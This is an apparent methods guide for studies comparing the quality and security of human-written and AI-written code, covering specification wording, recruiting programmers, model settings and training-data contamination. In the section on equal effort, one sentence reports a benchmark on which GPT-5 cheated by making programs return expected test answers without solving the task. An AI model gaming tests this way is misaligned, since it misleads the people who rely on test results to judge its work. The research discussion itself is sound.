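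A whole application has no single function signature, so the specification should instead list its HTTP routes, the addresses at which a web server accepts requests. For each route, it should give the method (such as GET for reading or POST for sending), the path, the fields of the request and the reply, the status code for every outcome and whether the user must be logged in. For example, `GET /files/{name}` might return the file with code 200, or reply with code 404 if there is no such file. Specifying status codes is especially important for security tests. If a user asks for somebody else's file, one server may answer 403 ("forbidden") and another 404 ("not found") to avoid revealing that the file exists. Both are secure, but a test that accepts only 403 would fail the second server. The specification also has to fix how the server starts, which port it listens on and where it keeps its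 data.

People misread specifications too. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, asked 138 developers to write code that stores a user's password. Only 99 did so. Another 19 wrote code that checks a password at login, and 15 wrote code that checks whether the password contains suitable characters. Three sent the password over the network, and one insisted on storing passwords in alphabetical order. A researcher can catch misreadings before the study starts by giving the draft specification to two or three programmers who will not take part and comparing what they build.

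### Whether to mention security

A single sentence about security can change the code people write. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) had 20 computer science students build the registration and login code for a social network. A secure program adds a random value, the salt, to the password and saves the result of a one-way calculation, the hash, instead of the password itself. The researchers told half of the students to store the passwords securely and told the other half only that the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use.

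The students without the instruction stored the passwords in plain text. Hallett and colleagues summarise the study slightly differently, reporting that 10% of them attempted a secure solution, compared with 70% of the students with the instruction. Each group had ten students. Some of the uninstructed students said afterwards that they would have protected the passwords in a commercial product. A later study by Naiakshina and colleagues tested this explanation with freelance developers, who also rarely protected passwords unless asked. Some students who followed the instruction used outdated methods.

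Hallett and colleagues tried a gentler prompt, asking some of their 138 developers to write a specification before any code, without mentioning security. On a seven-point scale for secure password storage, these developers averaged 1.03 and the others averaged 0.47. Only two people reached six points, the mark for industry best practice. Planning helped a little, but most developers did not think of protecting the passwords on their own.

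In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) gave 424 Python tasks that invite security flaws to two models, GPT-4o and the smaller LLaMA 3.1-8B, and tried five versions of the standing instructions. The first version was a bare request for a solution. The second added rules about format and style. The third asked for secure code and named well-known security guidelines, and the fourth asked for secure code without naming them. The fifth added to the fourth a warning that the code may be exposed to "malicious inputs or untrusted users".

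The effect was largely on whether the models wrote code at all. GPT-4o returned no usable program for 338 of the 424 tasks with the bare request, but for only 37 to 52 with the longer versions. Among GPT-4o's usable programs, the share with at least one finding fell from 76.3% with the format rules to 72.0% with the warning about untrusted users. LLaMA's share fell further, from 75.0% to 65.0%, but it also returned no usable code for 150 tasks with the warning, compared with 51 with the format rules. LLaMA's two percentages therefore cover different sets of tasks, and the fall may partly reflect which tasks had no usable code.

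The security instructions also changed what the models built. Urmi and colleagues inspected 15 tasks by hand for programs that removed or replaced a risky construct the task explicitly required. GPT-4o did this in 3 of the 15 tasks with only the format rules, and in 9 or 10 with the security instructions. A typical change was to replace `eval()`, which runs any text as code, with a safer way of reading the text. That may be good engineering, but the program no longer follows the specification, and a comparison would set it against a human program that does. Before making the comparison, researchers should ensure that no task requires a construct that the security instructions discourage.

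These studies show that the wording can change the result for either side, but not that people respond more strongly to a security instruction than models do. The student study recorded whether people attempted protection on one task, while Urmi and colleagues counted any warning on 424 tasks, some of which required risky code. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The safest design uses two versions of each specification, one with the security information and one without, and reports the results separately. Programs written without it show what the writers do by default, while those written with it show whether the writers can protect a program once they know it needs protection.

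The extra sentence should describe the situation and leave the remedy to the writer. For example, "Untrusted users choose the file name" is a fact that a programmer on a real project would know, and the writer still has to work out what it implies. "Prevent path traversal" names the flaw, so it mainly tests whether the writer knows the standard fix.

### One specification in two versions

Take a function that returns a stored file, with the signature `read_upload(base_dir: str, name: str) -> bytes`. The first version of the specification does not mention who supplies the name:

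> Write the Python function `read_upload(base_dir: str, name: str) -> bytes`. It returns the contents of the file `name` in the folder `base_dir`. The name may include subfolders, as in `2026/report.pdf`. If `base_dir` contains no such file, raise `FileNotFoundError`. Use only the standard library of Python 3.13. Do not print anything or ask for input. Reply with the code only.

The second version is identical except for one more sentence after the one about subfolders: "The name comes from untrusted users." Here are three ways to write the body, with `Path` from Python's standard library:

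```python
# A: join the folder and the name
return Path(base_dir, name).read_bytes()

# B: keep only the part of the name after the last slash
return Path(base_dir, Path(name).name).read_bytes()

# C: work out the full path, then check that it is inside the folder
base = Path(base_dir).resolve()
path = (base / name).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(base):
    raise FileNotFoundError(name)
return path.read_bytes()
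```

In a path, `..` means the folder above. An attacker who enters `../secret.txt` therefore asks for a file outside `base_dir`, a flaw called path traversal and listed as CWE-22. A name that starts with a slash is just as dangerous, because Python then ignores `base_dir` altogether. The three bodies behave as follows if the folder contains both `report.pdf` and `2026/report.pdf`:

| Name | A | B | C |
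|---|---|---|---|
| `report.pdf` | correct file | correct file | correct file |
| `2026/report.pdf` | correct file | wrong file (`report.pdf`) | correct file |
| `missing.pdf` | `FileNotFoundError` | `FileNotFoundError` | `FileNotFoundError` |
| `../secret.txt` | returns the secret file | `FileNotFoundError` | `FileNotFoundError` |
| `/etc/passwd` | returns a system file | `FileNotFoundError` | `FileNotFoundError` |

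Body A passes every functional test and fails both attacks. Body B resists the attacks but returns the wrong file when the name includes a subfolder. If the specification didn't mention subfolders, nobody could say whether B was wrong, and a writer who chose it out of caution might lose a point for missing an unstated requirement.

The error clause needs the same care. A sentence such as "raise `ValueError` if the name leads outside `base_dir`" would make the tests easy to write but would describe the attack to every writer, including those who receive the first version. The `FileNotFoundError` clause avoids this because it already covers any file that is not in the folder. Some writers will still choose a different error for a suspicious name, so the exploit test should count an attack as successful only if the function returns the contents of the outside file.

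Whether body A counts as a mistake depends on the version. A would be harmless if the names came from a fixed list inside the program, and a programmer who knew this might prefer it for its simplicity. With the first version, the writer has to guess where the names come from, though the word "upload" in the function's name hints that outsiders are involved. The attack results then show which assumption each writer makes by default. With the second version, A is clearly a mistake.

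Which side writes safer programs can depend on the version of the specification. Suppose that 20% of the human programs and 40% of the AI programs withstand the attacks with the first version, and that 80% of the human programs and 60% of the AI programs do with the second. Researchers would report that the model writes safer code if they used only the first version, and that people do if they used only the second. Each person should receive only one version, chosen at random, because someone who has read the sentence about untrusted users will remember it. A model can write programs for both versions if it has no memory of earlier requests.

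## Obtaining the human programs

A researcher can collect programs that people have already published or pay people to write new ones. Published code costs almost nothing, but better or more polished programs are more likely to be public and easy to find. With commissioned code, the researcher can give people and models the same conditions, but has to find, pay and supervise the programmers.

### Published code

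The Python and Java functions in the Naples study come from CodeSearchNet, a 2019 collection of documented functions from public GitHub projects. Its makers sorted the projects by popularity. Popular projects tend to have maintainers who review changes and users who report failures, so much of their code has been corrected several times. Improta and colleagues recognise this in their results and describe the problems in the human functions as typical of mature codebases. The AI versions are unrevised first drafts. A project's version history can narrow this difference because it usually holds each function as its author first submitted it, though the author may have written several private drafts before that.

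Contest solutions are selected in a different way, because people seldom publish failed attempts. For each Advent of Code puzzle, Egli and Balebako took about five Python solutions by people who ranked high on the public leaderboard. For each w3resource exercise, they used the only published solution. All the human programs ran without errors, which they call a ceiling effect and do not present as typical of programmers. They could have included more ordinary programmers by drawing at random from the hundreds of solutions on GitHub, but only those willing to publish their work.

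Commissioned programs look much rougher than leaderboard solutions. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, the preprint of their 2023 trial, asked 58 students to write a C program. About a third of the submissions did not compile, and the share was similar for students with and without an AI assistant. A model that fails to produce a working program one time in ten would compare well with these students but badly with the leaderboard solutions.

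### A reversal in measured complexity

The source of the human code can also change which side seems to write simpler programs. In cyclomatic complexity, code without branches scores 1 and each `if` or loop adds 1. Two of the comparisons point in opposite directions:

| Comparison | Source of the human code | Human mean | Model means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues, Python | GitHub projects | 4.02 | 2.18 to 2.71 (average 2.47) |
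| Improta and colleagues, Java | GitHub projects | 3.68 | 2.06 to 2.51 (average 2.22) |
| Improta and colleagues, C | GitHub projects | 5.97 | 1.99 to 4.68 (average 3.29) |
| Egli and Balebako, Python | Leaderboard and teaching site | 2.9 | 3.3 (GPT-4o mini), 4.2 (GPT-5 nano), 5.2 (GPT-5 mini) |

The human figures differ as expected, because functions that people have extended for years accumulate more branches than puzzle solutions. But the model figures also differ, in the opposite direction, so the source of the human code cannot explain the whole reversal. Egli and Balebako used newer models and different tasks, and measured complexity only in programs that gave the right answer. Some of their models never solved certain exercises, so each model's average covers a different mix of easy and hard ones.

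Other comparisons with reference solutions have had similar results. Kadam cites one in which the models' code was "shorter yet more complicated" than the canonical solutions, which are the reference answers supplied with a set of exercises. People who write reference answers have a reason to keep them simple. A researcher could test the effect of the human programs' source directly by keeping the tasks and the AI programs fixed and changing only the human programs, for instance by using five top solutions per puzzle and then five random ones.

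The repository gap may also be smaller for newer models. The older models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, but on the 600 CQBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's functions averaged 98.7% of the human length in Python, 94.9% in Java and 78.7% in C. Those tasks are not a random sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that such short code was a trait of the older models rather than of AI models in general.

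### Why one programmer is not enough

People differ from one another as well as from models. The classic evidence comes from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), which tested a proposal for safer software in which several teams write the same program and the computer follows the majority answer. The proposal relies on programmers making different mistakes.

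In Knight and Leveson's experiment, twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to examine simulated radar data, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another. Each program counted as finished once it passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran every program on one million further tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

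The programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines. Six never failed, and the median program failed 97 times. The worst failed 9,656 times, which is just under 1% of the tests but more than half of all the failures in the experiment. A researcher who had hired only one of these students at random would have had a 22% chance of getting a program that never failed. Hiring the worst programmer would have produced a human failure rate about 14 times the group's average. The human programs in the comparison by Licorish and colleagues may be similarly unrepresentative, because a single student wrote all 72 of them.

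Experience did not reliably prevent faults. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that others had also made. Shared mistakes were common. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if the programmers had erred independently. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

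A comparison with AI needs several programmers for each task. Adding programmers does not make up for having too few tasks, because twenty people may all have trouble with the same difficult step.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI agents in 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 tests and ran them on a million more.

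| | Students (1986) | Agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Median number of failures | 97 | 0 |
| Mean number of failures | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |

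The agents' programs look more reliable, but the conditions were unequal. The students could keep debugging until their programs passed the 200 tests, while each agent combination had one run. Twelve of those runs never produced the required program, five produced one that crashed immediately and four produced wrong answers in the first tests. If these 21 count as failures, the agents' share of flawless programs falls from 56% to 39%, which is still above the students' 22%. The students all had to use Pascal, whereas the agents also wrote Python and Rust and did best in Python. The specification has been public for decades, so solutions may have been in the models' training data.

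The agents also repeated one another's mistakes. Many drew the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. The two circles differ if the triangle formed by the points has an angle wider than 90 degrees. A comparison based on one program from one model would be as unreliable as one based on a single student.

### Commissioning new programs

Programs of this size are expensive to commission. The students logged an average of 5.4 hours reading the specification, 15.7 hours designing and 26.6 hours debugging, almost 48 hours in all. Hiring 27 professionals for that long at an assumed $60 an hour would cost about $77,000. Egli and Balebako paid roughly $10 for about 3,900 short AI programs. Tasks of an hour or two are therefore more realistic for commissioned work. For example, 30 people who each solve six of 60 tasks produce three programs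 per task. Each person should receive a random set of tasks in random order, so that tiredness does not always affect the same tasks.

Researchers find programmers through universities, freelance platforms, online communities and companies, and each source attracts different people. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) recruited through mailing lists and word of mouth at two universities and four companies. Candidates had to interpret a simple loop, which shows little more than that they can read code. Of 54 recruits, 47 remained after some failed this check or left early. Two thirds of these were undergraduates and 15% were professionals.

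Students may be an acceptable substitute for professionals for some purposes. Sandoval and colleagues cite research in which the two groups did similarly well on several measures of code quality. In Perry and colleagues' data, there was no clear difference in security between students and other participants, but the study included so few professionals that only a large difference would have shown. Participants who had taken a security class did somewhat better (p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). Researchers should record security training separately from job title, since a senior developer may have had none.

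Many volunteers also drop out. Sandoval and colleagues offered $50 and two weeks for their C assignment, and 58 of the 105 people who signed up submitted code. Those who dropped out may have been busier or less able than the others. If they were less able, the remaining programs look better than the whole group's would have. Researchers should therefore report how many people began each task, just as they should count the models' empty replies.

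Time limits should be tested in a trial run. Perry and colleagues paid $30 for a session of up to two hours with six tasks. Participants took 11 to 14 minutes on most of these and 31 minutes on the C task. Under such a limit, people may leave out checks that they would add at work. If the limit is generous, they can test and revise many times, as the 1986 students did, and the model should then be allowed to do the same.

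Programmers also ask questions about the specification, and the answers change the task. Knight and Leveson answered by e-mail, and when a question revealed a flaw in the specification, they sent the reply to every programmer. The AI models should receive the corrected specification too. The simplest way to ensure this is to generate the AI programs after the last human program arrives.

### People working with an assistant

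Many programmers now work with AI, so comparing models only with people working alone leaves out a common way of producing code. Researchers can add a third group of people who solve the same tasks with an AI assistant. They should assign participants to this group at random, because if participants chose for themselves, the difference between the groups would partly reflect who likes using assistants.

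Sandoval and colleagues asked students to write eleven functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and can easily make dangerous mistakes. Twenty-nine students worked alone, and 29 had an AI assistant that suggested a few lines at a time. The researchers also produced 30 programs without any person by asking three OpenAI models for one function after another, retrying up to ten times if a function did not compile.

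Three of the researchers looked for security bugs together, without knowing which group had written the code. They concluded that the assisted group's rate of critical bugs was at most 10% higher than that of the students working alone. They took the 10% margin from medical trials, where it separates tolerable side effects from intolerable ones. The result rules out a large increase but is consistent with a small increase or a decrease. The assisted students also wrote longer programs (281 lines on average against 248), so the same number of bugs per line would mean about 13% more bugs per program.

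In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. This does not show that the suggestions were safer, because that depends on how much of the code came from each source. The model-only group provides little evidence about security because auditing was slow, at 66 person-hours for the whole exercise, and the researchers checked only five of the 30 programs.

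Perry and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and had 14 people work without one. They rated each solution by hand. The table shows the share of participants with a fully secure solution, leaving out a sixth task that proved too vague:

| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
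| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The folder task closely resembles `read_upload`, and its text explicitly required that files outside the folder stay out of reach, but most people in both groups failed it. Body C first works out where the path leads. The assistant often skipped that step and checked only whether the path began with the folder's name.

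The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In a group of 14, each person accounts for about seven percentage points. Simple comparisons showed significant differences for some mistakes, such as SQL injection, which affected 36% of the solutions written with the assistant and 7% of those written without it. After Perry and colleagues controlled for security training, student status and years of programming, and corrected for multiple tests, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task. The effect across all tasks combined just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The direction is the same on four of the five tasks, so the assistant probably did harm, but by an uncertain amount.

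The two experiments agree more than their headline findings suggest. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, the task that departed from the overall result was in C, the language that Sandoval and colleagues also used. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) looks back on the Sandoval trial and notes that people make so many mistakes in C that these could hide an effect of the assistant, and that a web application might give the opposite result. Sandoval adds that "no worse than control" does not mean safe, since both groups wrote many bugs.

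Assistants can also change how long people take. The assisted students in the C trial finished sooner, but Egli and Balebako report a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools. The same time limit could therefore put pressure on one group and not the other, so it is worth recording each person's hours.

The assistant in the C trial could add at most 64 tokens at a time, while a current agent can write the whole program and leave the person to read it. Researchers planning a new experiment have to specify which of these counts as assisted work. They should also save the prompts, the accepted code and the person's later edits, because the human contribution can be large. In the study by Perry and colleagues, 87% of the secure solutions differed considerably from anything the assistant had suggested. The assisted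 group should use the same model as the AI-only group, because otherwise researchers cannot separate the effect of the person from the effect of a different model.

### AI-written code in the human sample

Code that researchers collect as human-written may now be AI-written. Improta and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of the code in open-source projects. Egli and Balebako used leaderboard solutions to puzzles from December 2024, when AI assistants were already common, so some of those solutions may be partly AI-written.

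AI-written code mislabeled as human shrinks the measured gap, as it may have done in CodeRabbit's data. Suppose that 20% of human-written programs and 30% of AI-written programs have a certain flaw, and that AI wrote three in ten of the programs labeled human. The measured human flaw rate is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 30% = 23%, and the measured gap falls from 10 points to 7. A researcher who knew the share of AI code could correct for it, but in published code that share is usually unknown.

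AI-code detectors are a poor way to screen AI-written code out of the human programs. According to Improta and colleagues, they lose accuracy on data, languages and settings other than those they were built for. They can also bias the comparison. If a detector removes every human program that resembles AI code, the remaining human programs will differ from the AI programs partly as a result of the filtering.

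The date of the code is better evidence that a person wrote it. GitHub opened Copilot to a limited group in 2021 and to the public in June 2022, so AI is very unlikely to have written code that was already public in 2020. The Python and Java functions in the Naples study meet this condition because the collection dates from 2019. The C functions come from The Vault, a collection published in 2023, so a researcher would need to check when each one was last changed, since somebody may have used an assistant to rewrite an old function.

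Like old contest puzzles, old code has probably appeared in models' training data. Improta and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes their conclusions cautious, since a model that remembered the originals would write code closer to them and shrink the measured differences. That reasoning works when a study finds a difference, but if it finds none, the model may have remembered the human program. Old code can also rely on outdated libraries, which should not be held against the programmer.

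Researchers who use published code must therefore choose between old programs that the models may have been trained on and new programs that AI may have written. Commissioning new code avoids both problems if the researchers can establish how people wrote it. Perry and colleagues had participants work in a virtual machine on the researchers' computer and recorded the screen, so they could trace each mistake to the participant, the internet or the assistant. The students in the C trial worked from home in an online editor that saved a copy of their code every minute and could not connect to other models.

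Both studies let the participants without an assistant search the web, which was reasonable at the time. Search results may now include AI-written code, so the researcher should provide the documentation offline or limit access to a list of approved sites. The researcher can then check the saved copies of each program for outside code. If forty finished lines appear within a minute, the participant probably didn't write them.

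## Generating the AI programs

Before a model writes a program, the researcher makes a dozen choices about how to ask for it, many by accepting a default. Other researchers cannot repeat or judge the result unless the study reports these choices. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) cites a check of 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and published their materials. Only five of these had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five could be fully reproduced.

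### Settings to fix and report

The table adapts the guidelines to a comparison of programs:

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Full version name, the company or machine that ran it, and the dates of the runs |
| Prompt | Complete text, including standing instructions, and the rule for choosing any examples |
| Temperature | The value, even if it is the default |
| Reasoning effort | The chosen level, and the number of reasoning tokens if the company discloses it |
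| Output limit | The number of tokens, and whether reasoning counts towards it |
| Tools | Compiler, tests, analysers, web access |
| Attempts | Number per task, and which of them enter the analysis |

A product name is not enough to identify a model. Baltes and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot have used the same underlying models and still give very different answers, because Copilot adds material from the user's project. Some companies supply a code, called a fingerprint, that changes when they alter the system behind a model. Researchers can use it to detect a change but not to restore the old system. They should therefore save every raw reply, as Egli and Balebako's software does, and include at least one open model, whose files other people can download and run.

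Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so researchers sometimes use 0 hoping to get the same program every time. Baltes and colleagues warn that this often fails. Tiny rounding differences on graphics processors can change one token and everything after it. A temperature of 0 can also make the output worse. Kadam, who found that the companies behind closed models offered no temperature control, ran every configuration three times to see how much the results varied.

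Reasoning effort determines how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Researchers can easily let models do unequal amounts of work without noticing. Kadam matched budgets by the number of calls to a model, but Claude Opus 5.5's developer does not disclose the model's reasoning tokens, so outsiders cannot tell how much computation each call involved.

Baltes and colleagues cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which prompt formatting choices alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A format that helped one model often did little for another, so using a single prompt can favour one of the models under test. A researcher can try several prompts on practice tasks, with the same number of trials for each model, and then use the chosen prompts unchanged for the real tasks.

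### Equal effort

A study that compares a model's single answers with finished human programs compares first drafts with revised work. Each way of running a model has a human counterpart:

| What the model may do | Comparable condition for people |
|---|---|
| Answer once, without running code | Write the program in a plain text editor and submit it without compiling |
| Answer several times, after which a fixed rule picks one answer | Write several versions, after which the same rule picks one |
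| Edit files, compile and run the visible tests | Work normally, with the same compiler and tests |

Extra attempts can change the measurements considerably. Kadam had each of four models write four programs per task and kept the one with the best results from static analysers. For Claude Opus 5.5, this removed about 6 of the 21 maintainability warnings per thousand lines that a single attempt produced. Some of that reduction is to be expected, because the analysers used to choose the programs overlap with those used to count the warnings. Exploit tests give a more independent check because they were not used to choose the programs. On BaxBench, the joint pass rate rose by about 7 points for the three open models and by 2 points, which is within the margin of error, for Claude Opus 5.5. A study that allows one attempt may therefore understate the performance of weaker models more than that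 of stronger ones.

To equalize effort, it is more useful to give people and models the same opportunities than the same amount of time, since a person may need two hours for a task that a model finishes in a minute. Both should have the same compiler, documentation and visible tests, and be free to revise until they submit a finished program. A limit on cost or hours is still necessary, and the researcher should report how often each side reached it.

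The scoring tests should stay hidden from both the AI and the human programmers. A writer who can see them can make a program return the expected answers without solving the problem. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect this, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. Exploit tests should also stay hidden, because a program that someone has repaired after seeing the attack doesn't show what its author would have written alone.

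A similar problem arises if the model can use the analyser that later measures its code. Kadam tested a loop in which a model receives the analyser's findings and revises its program. Compared with a single attempt, the loop reduced maintainability and security findings per thousand lines by 61% to 65% on all four models. It did not raise the joint pass rate above that of the best of four attempts, and a second AI model gave its code lower marks for quality. The model should have an analyser only if the programmers in the study have one, in which case the researcher needs a different instrument for the final measurement.

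Even an agent that works on a project at length can produce a different program when run again. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (2026), Amplifying tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. It gave each agent six prompts in sequence to build a web application with logins, file uploads and administrator controls. It ran each agent three times on each of two web frameworks, FastAPI and Next.js, and attacked the finished applications with 33 exploit tests.

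Claude Code protected passwords with bcrypt in all six of its sessions, and Codex used other sound methods in all six of its own. But Codex wrote its own code for signing login tokens in at least two of its sessions, which is riskier than using an established library. A researcher who ran Codex only once could easily have missed this.

The framework made a bigger difference than the agent. Claude Code passed 96% of the tests on FastAPI and 73% on Next.js, while Codex passed 92% and 75%. Amplifying attributes about half of the gap between frameworks to protections built into FastAPI. If programmers used one framework and the agent used another, this gap would look like a difference between human-written and AI-written programs. Three runs per combination are too few to rank the two agents, and Amplifying did not test any human programmers.

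### The settings of the Naples study

Improta and colleagues generated one program per task with each model, using the default settings its makers recommend. They capped the output at 512 tokens, which they say comfortably exceeds the average length of the human functions, given as 79 to 87 tokens. But in C that is only about three tokens per line, so they were probably counting words. Models split text into smaller fragments, and a typical line of C takes perhaps ten. At that rate, the cap would cut off a function after about 50 lines. The human C functions average 26 lines with a standard deviation of 25, so the cap would have been too short for a noticeable minority of them.

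Improta and colleagues acknowledge that the cap can truncate the longest programs, and they leave unreadable functions out of the complexity measurements. This makes the remaining AI code look shorter and simpler, but it cannot explain the whole gap in length. Among Qwen2.5-Coder's C programs, 9.5% were unreadable for various reasons, and the average length was 12.5 lines. If all the unreadable programs had been 70 lines long, the average would rise to about 18 lines, still well below the average of 26 for human-written programs.

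DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder were quantised, meaning that their internal numbers were stored with less precision to save memory. Quantisation can change what a model writes, so Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting its level and method. The results are for these compressed versions, and the full models might have done better.

The OpenAI results combine the inherited GPT-3.5 programs in Python and Java with C programs written by gpt-oss-20B, because Improta and colleagues could not access GPT-3.5 under the same conditions as Xu and colleagues. To check whether the two models were interchangeable, they had gpt-oss-20B do 1,000 Python and 1,000 Java tasks chosen at random from those GPT-3.5 had already done.

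In both Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B wrote longer functions and less vulnerable code than GPT-3.5. Its Python programs had more ordinary defects, while the Java totals did not differ significantly. Some of these differences may come from the prompt, since GPT-3.5 was not given the function signatures. Whatever the cause, the calibration suggests that the security gap between human-written and AI-written code in these languages would have been smaller with gpt-oss-20B than with GPT-3.5.

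Improta and colleagues keep both OpenAI models under one heading because, they argue, the ranking of people and models stays the same and the OpenAI model is always the most human-like of the three. Their Python measurements do not quite support this. Qwen2.5-Coder's functions average 7.2 lines and GPT-3.5's 6.8, against 12.8 for people, and Qwen2.5-Coder is also slightly closer to people in the number of branches. Improta and colleagues rightly avoid conclusions that require the two OpenAI models to be equivalent. One of their main results, that people's C code had more severe security findings than any model's, does not depend on the switch between OpenAI models, because DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code in all three languages and show the same reversal.

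### Prompts that contain the answer

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) compares human solutions to programming puzzles with programs written by GPT-4o. The puzzles came from APPS, a public collection of 10,000 Python problems, most of which have several human solutions. The paper reports the exact model version, a temperature of 1 and an output limit of 2,048 tokens, so most of the settings are clear, but there is a problem with one of the prompts.

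Molison and colleagues ran GPT-4o under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained only the instruction and the question. In the fine-tuned condition, they first trained the model further on 240 questions with their answers. In the few-shot condition, they added all the human solutions stored with each question to the prompt for that same question, labelled as sample solutions. Their formula for this prompt contains only the instruction, the question and the sample solutions. Researchers normally take few-shot examples from other problems, to show the model what a good answer looks like.

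If the scripts did what the paper describes, GPT-4o received correct answers to the question it had to solve. The results fit this reading. Molison and colleagues ran 15 programs per condition and calculated Pass@1, the share of programs that pass on the first attempt:

| Condition | Pass@1 | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 1.0 | 15 of 15 |
| Few-shot | 0.86 | 13 of 15 |
| Zero-shot | 0.53 | 8 of 15 |
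| Fine-tuned | 0.47 | 7 of 15 |

(The results table rounds the few-shot figure to 0.87.) The few-shot condition's lead over the fine-tuned one therefore does not establish that examples work better than extra training. The zero-shot and fine-tuned results differ by only one program, which is far too little to rank them.

The leak also affects the quality results, because the few-shot programs may be human solutions that GPT-4o has rewritten. Only the zero-shot condition comes close to a fair comparison with people, and even there, APPS may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

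Unequal numbers of programs in each group can also distort the comparison. Molison and colleagues report human "bug rates" of 71% to 88%, but the percentages at each difficulty level add up to 100% across all four groups, so they are shares of all the bugs found, not rates per program. The fine-tuned model was tested on 480 questions, whereas the human collection holds several solutions for many of its 10,000 questions. A group with more programs would have a larger share of the bugs even if its code were no worse. The researcher can avoid this by generating the same number of programs per task for each condition, or at least by dividing each group's bug count by its number of programs.

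### Training-data contamination

Even if the prompt doesn't contain the answers, a model may have memorized them if the tasks or their solutions were in its training data. Only 33% of the 628 studies in Kadam's review considered this kind of contamination. Improta and colleagues argue that memorization only shrinks the measured differences. That argument fails for studies that find no difference, and in two other situations.

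The model may have memorised a better version of the code than the one the researcher uses as the human reference. Suppose that people and a model that has not memorised the code both leave a certain flaw in 20% of functions. Maintainers later fix the flaw in half of the affected human functions, but the researcher's copy predates the fixes. A model that memorised the fixed versions would leave the flaw in 10% of functions, and the study would report that AI code has half as many flaws as human code, although the difference comes entirely from contamination.

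The argument also fails if the researcher recruits programmers to solve public tasks. The model's training data may include thousands of solutions, while the programmers see the task for the first time. Memorisation then makes the model's programs more like the published solutions and less like the new human programs, and it can widen a gap in the model's favour.

A high score alone doesn't prove contamination. Kadam found losses of up to 11 points on HumanEval+ but not on later contests, mostly in Claude Opus 5.5 and the open model Gemma 4 31B, which each solved about 96% of the exercises in one attempt. Kadam suggests that the models may have memorised the exercises, or that scores already near 100% could do little but fall, but the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

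A model cannot have trained on tasks published after its training data ends, but companies do not always publish that date. None of the makers of the open models in Kadam's wider test did, so Kadam used contests held after 1 July 2026. The model's release date is a safe substitute if the company has not updated the model since. An agent that can search the web or read a project's later version history may also find the human reference while it works, so the researcher should remove that history and give the agent the same approved documentation as the programmers.

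### The lag between studies and models

Models change in the months it takes to run and publish a study. For *Security of LLM-generated Code*, published in May 2026, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 Python prompts to seven tools. These included Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released in the first half of 2024, about two years before the paper appeared. For Google Gemini and Perplexity AI, their account of the code generation names the product but not the model version. They found vulnerabilities in the code of all seven tools, most of them critical or high in severity. The study includes no human-written programs.

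Other researchers test new models much sooner after release. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (August 2026) examines whether code from Claude Opus 4.8 (released that May), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 complies with SOC 2, a standard for auditing how companies protect customer data. Kadam's October review includes GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, but compares their code's security and maintainability with that of code from other models, not people.

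Claude Opus 4.8 appears to be the newest model in a published matched comparison with human programs. Improta and colleagues ran it only on CQBench's 600 selected tasks. No published matched comparison seems to include a model from the second half of 2026 yet.

The lag probably makes AI code look worse than it now is. Across the thirteen models in Kadam's wider test, those that solved more contest problems also wrote code with fewer warnings and fewer exploitable flaws. On CWEval, a set of tasks that checks function and security together, the leading closed models passed both checks 73% to 75% of the time, compared with 45% to 49% for the three weakest open models. Speed did not improve in the same way. The gap between human and AI code in an older study may therefore have changed, whichever was ahead.

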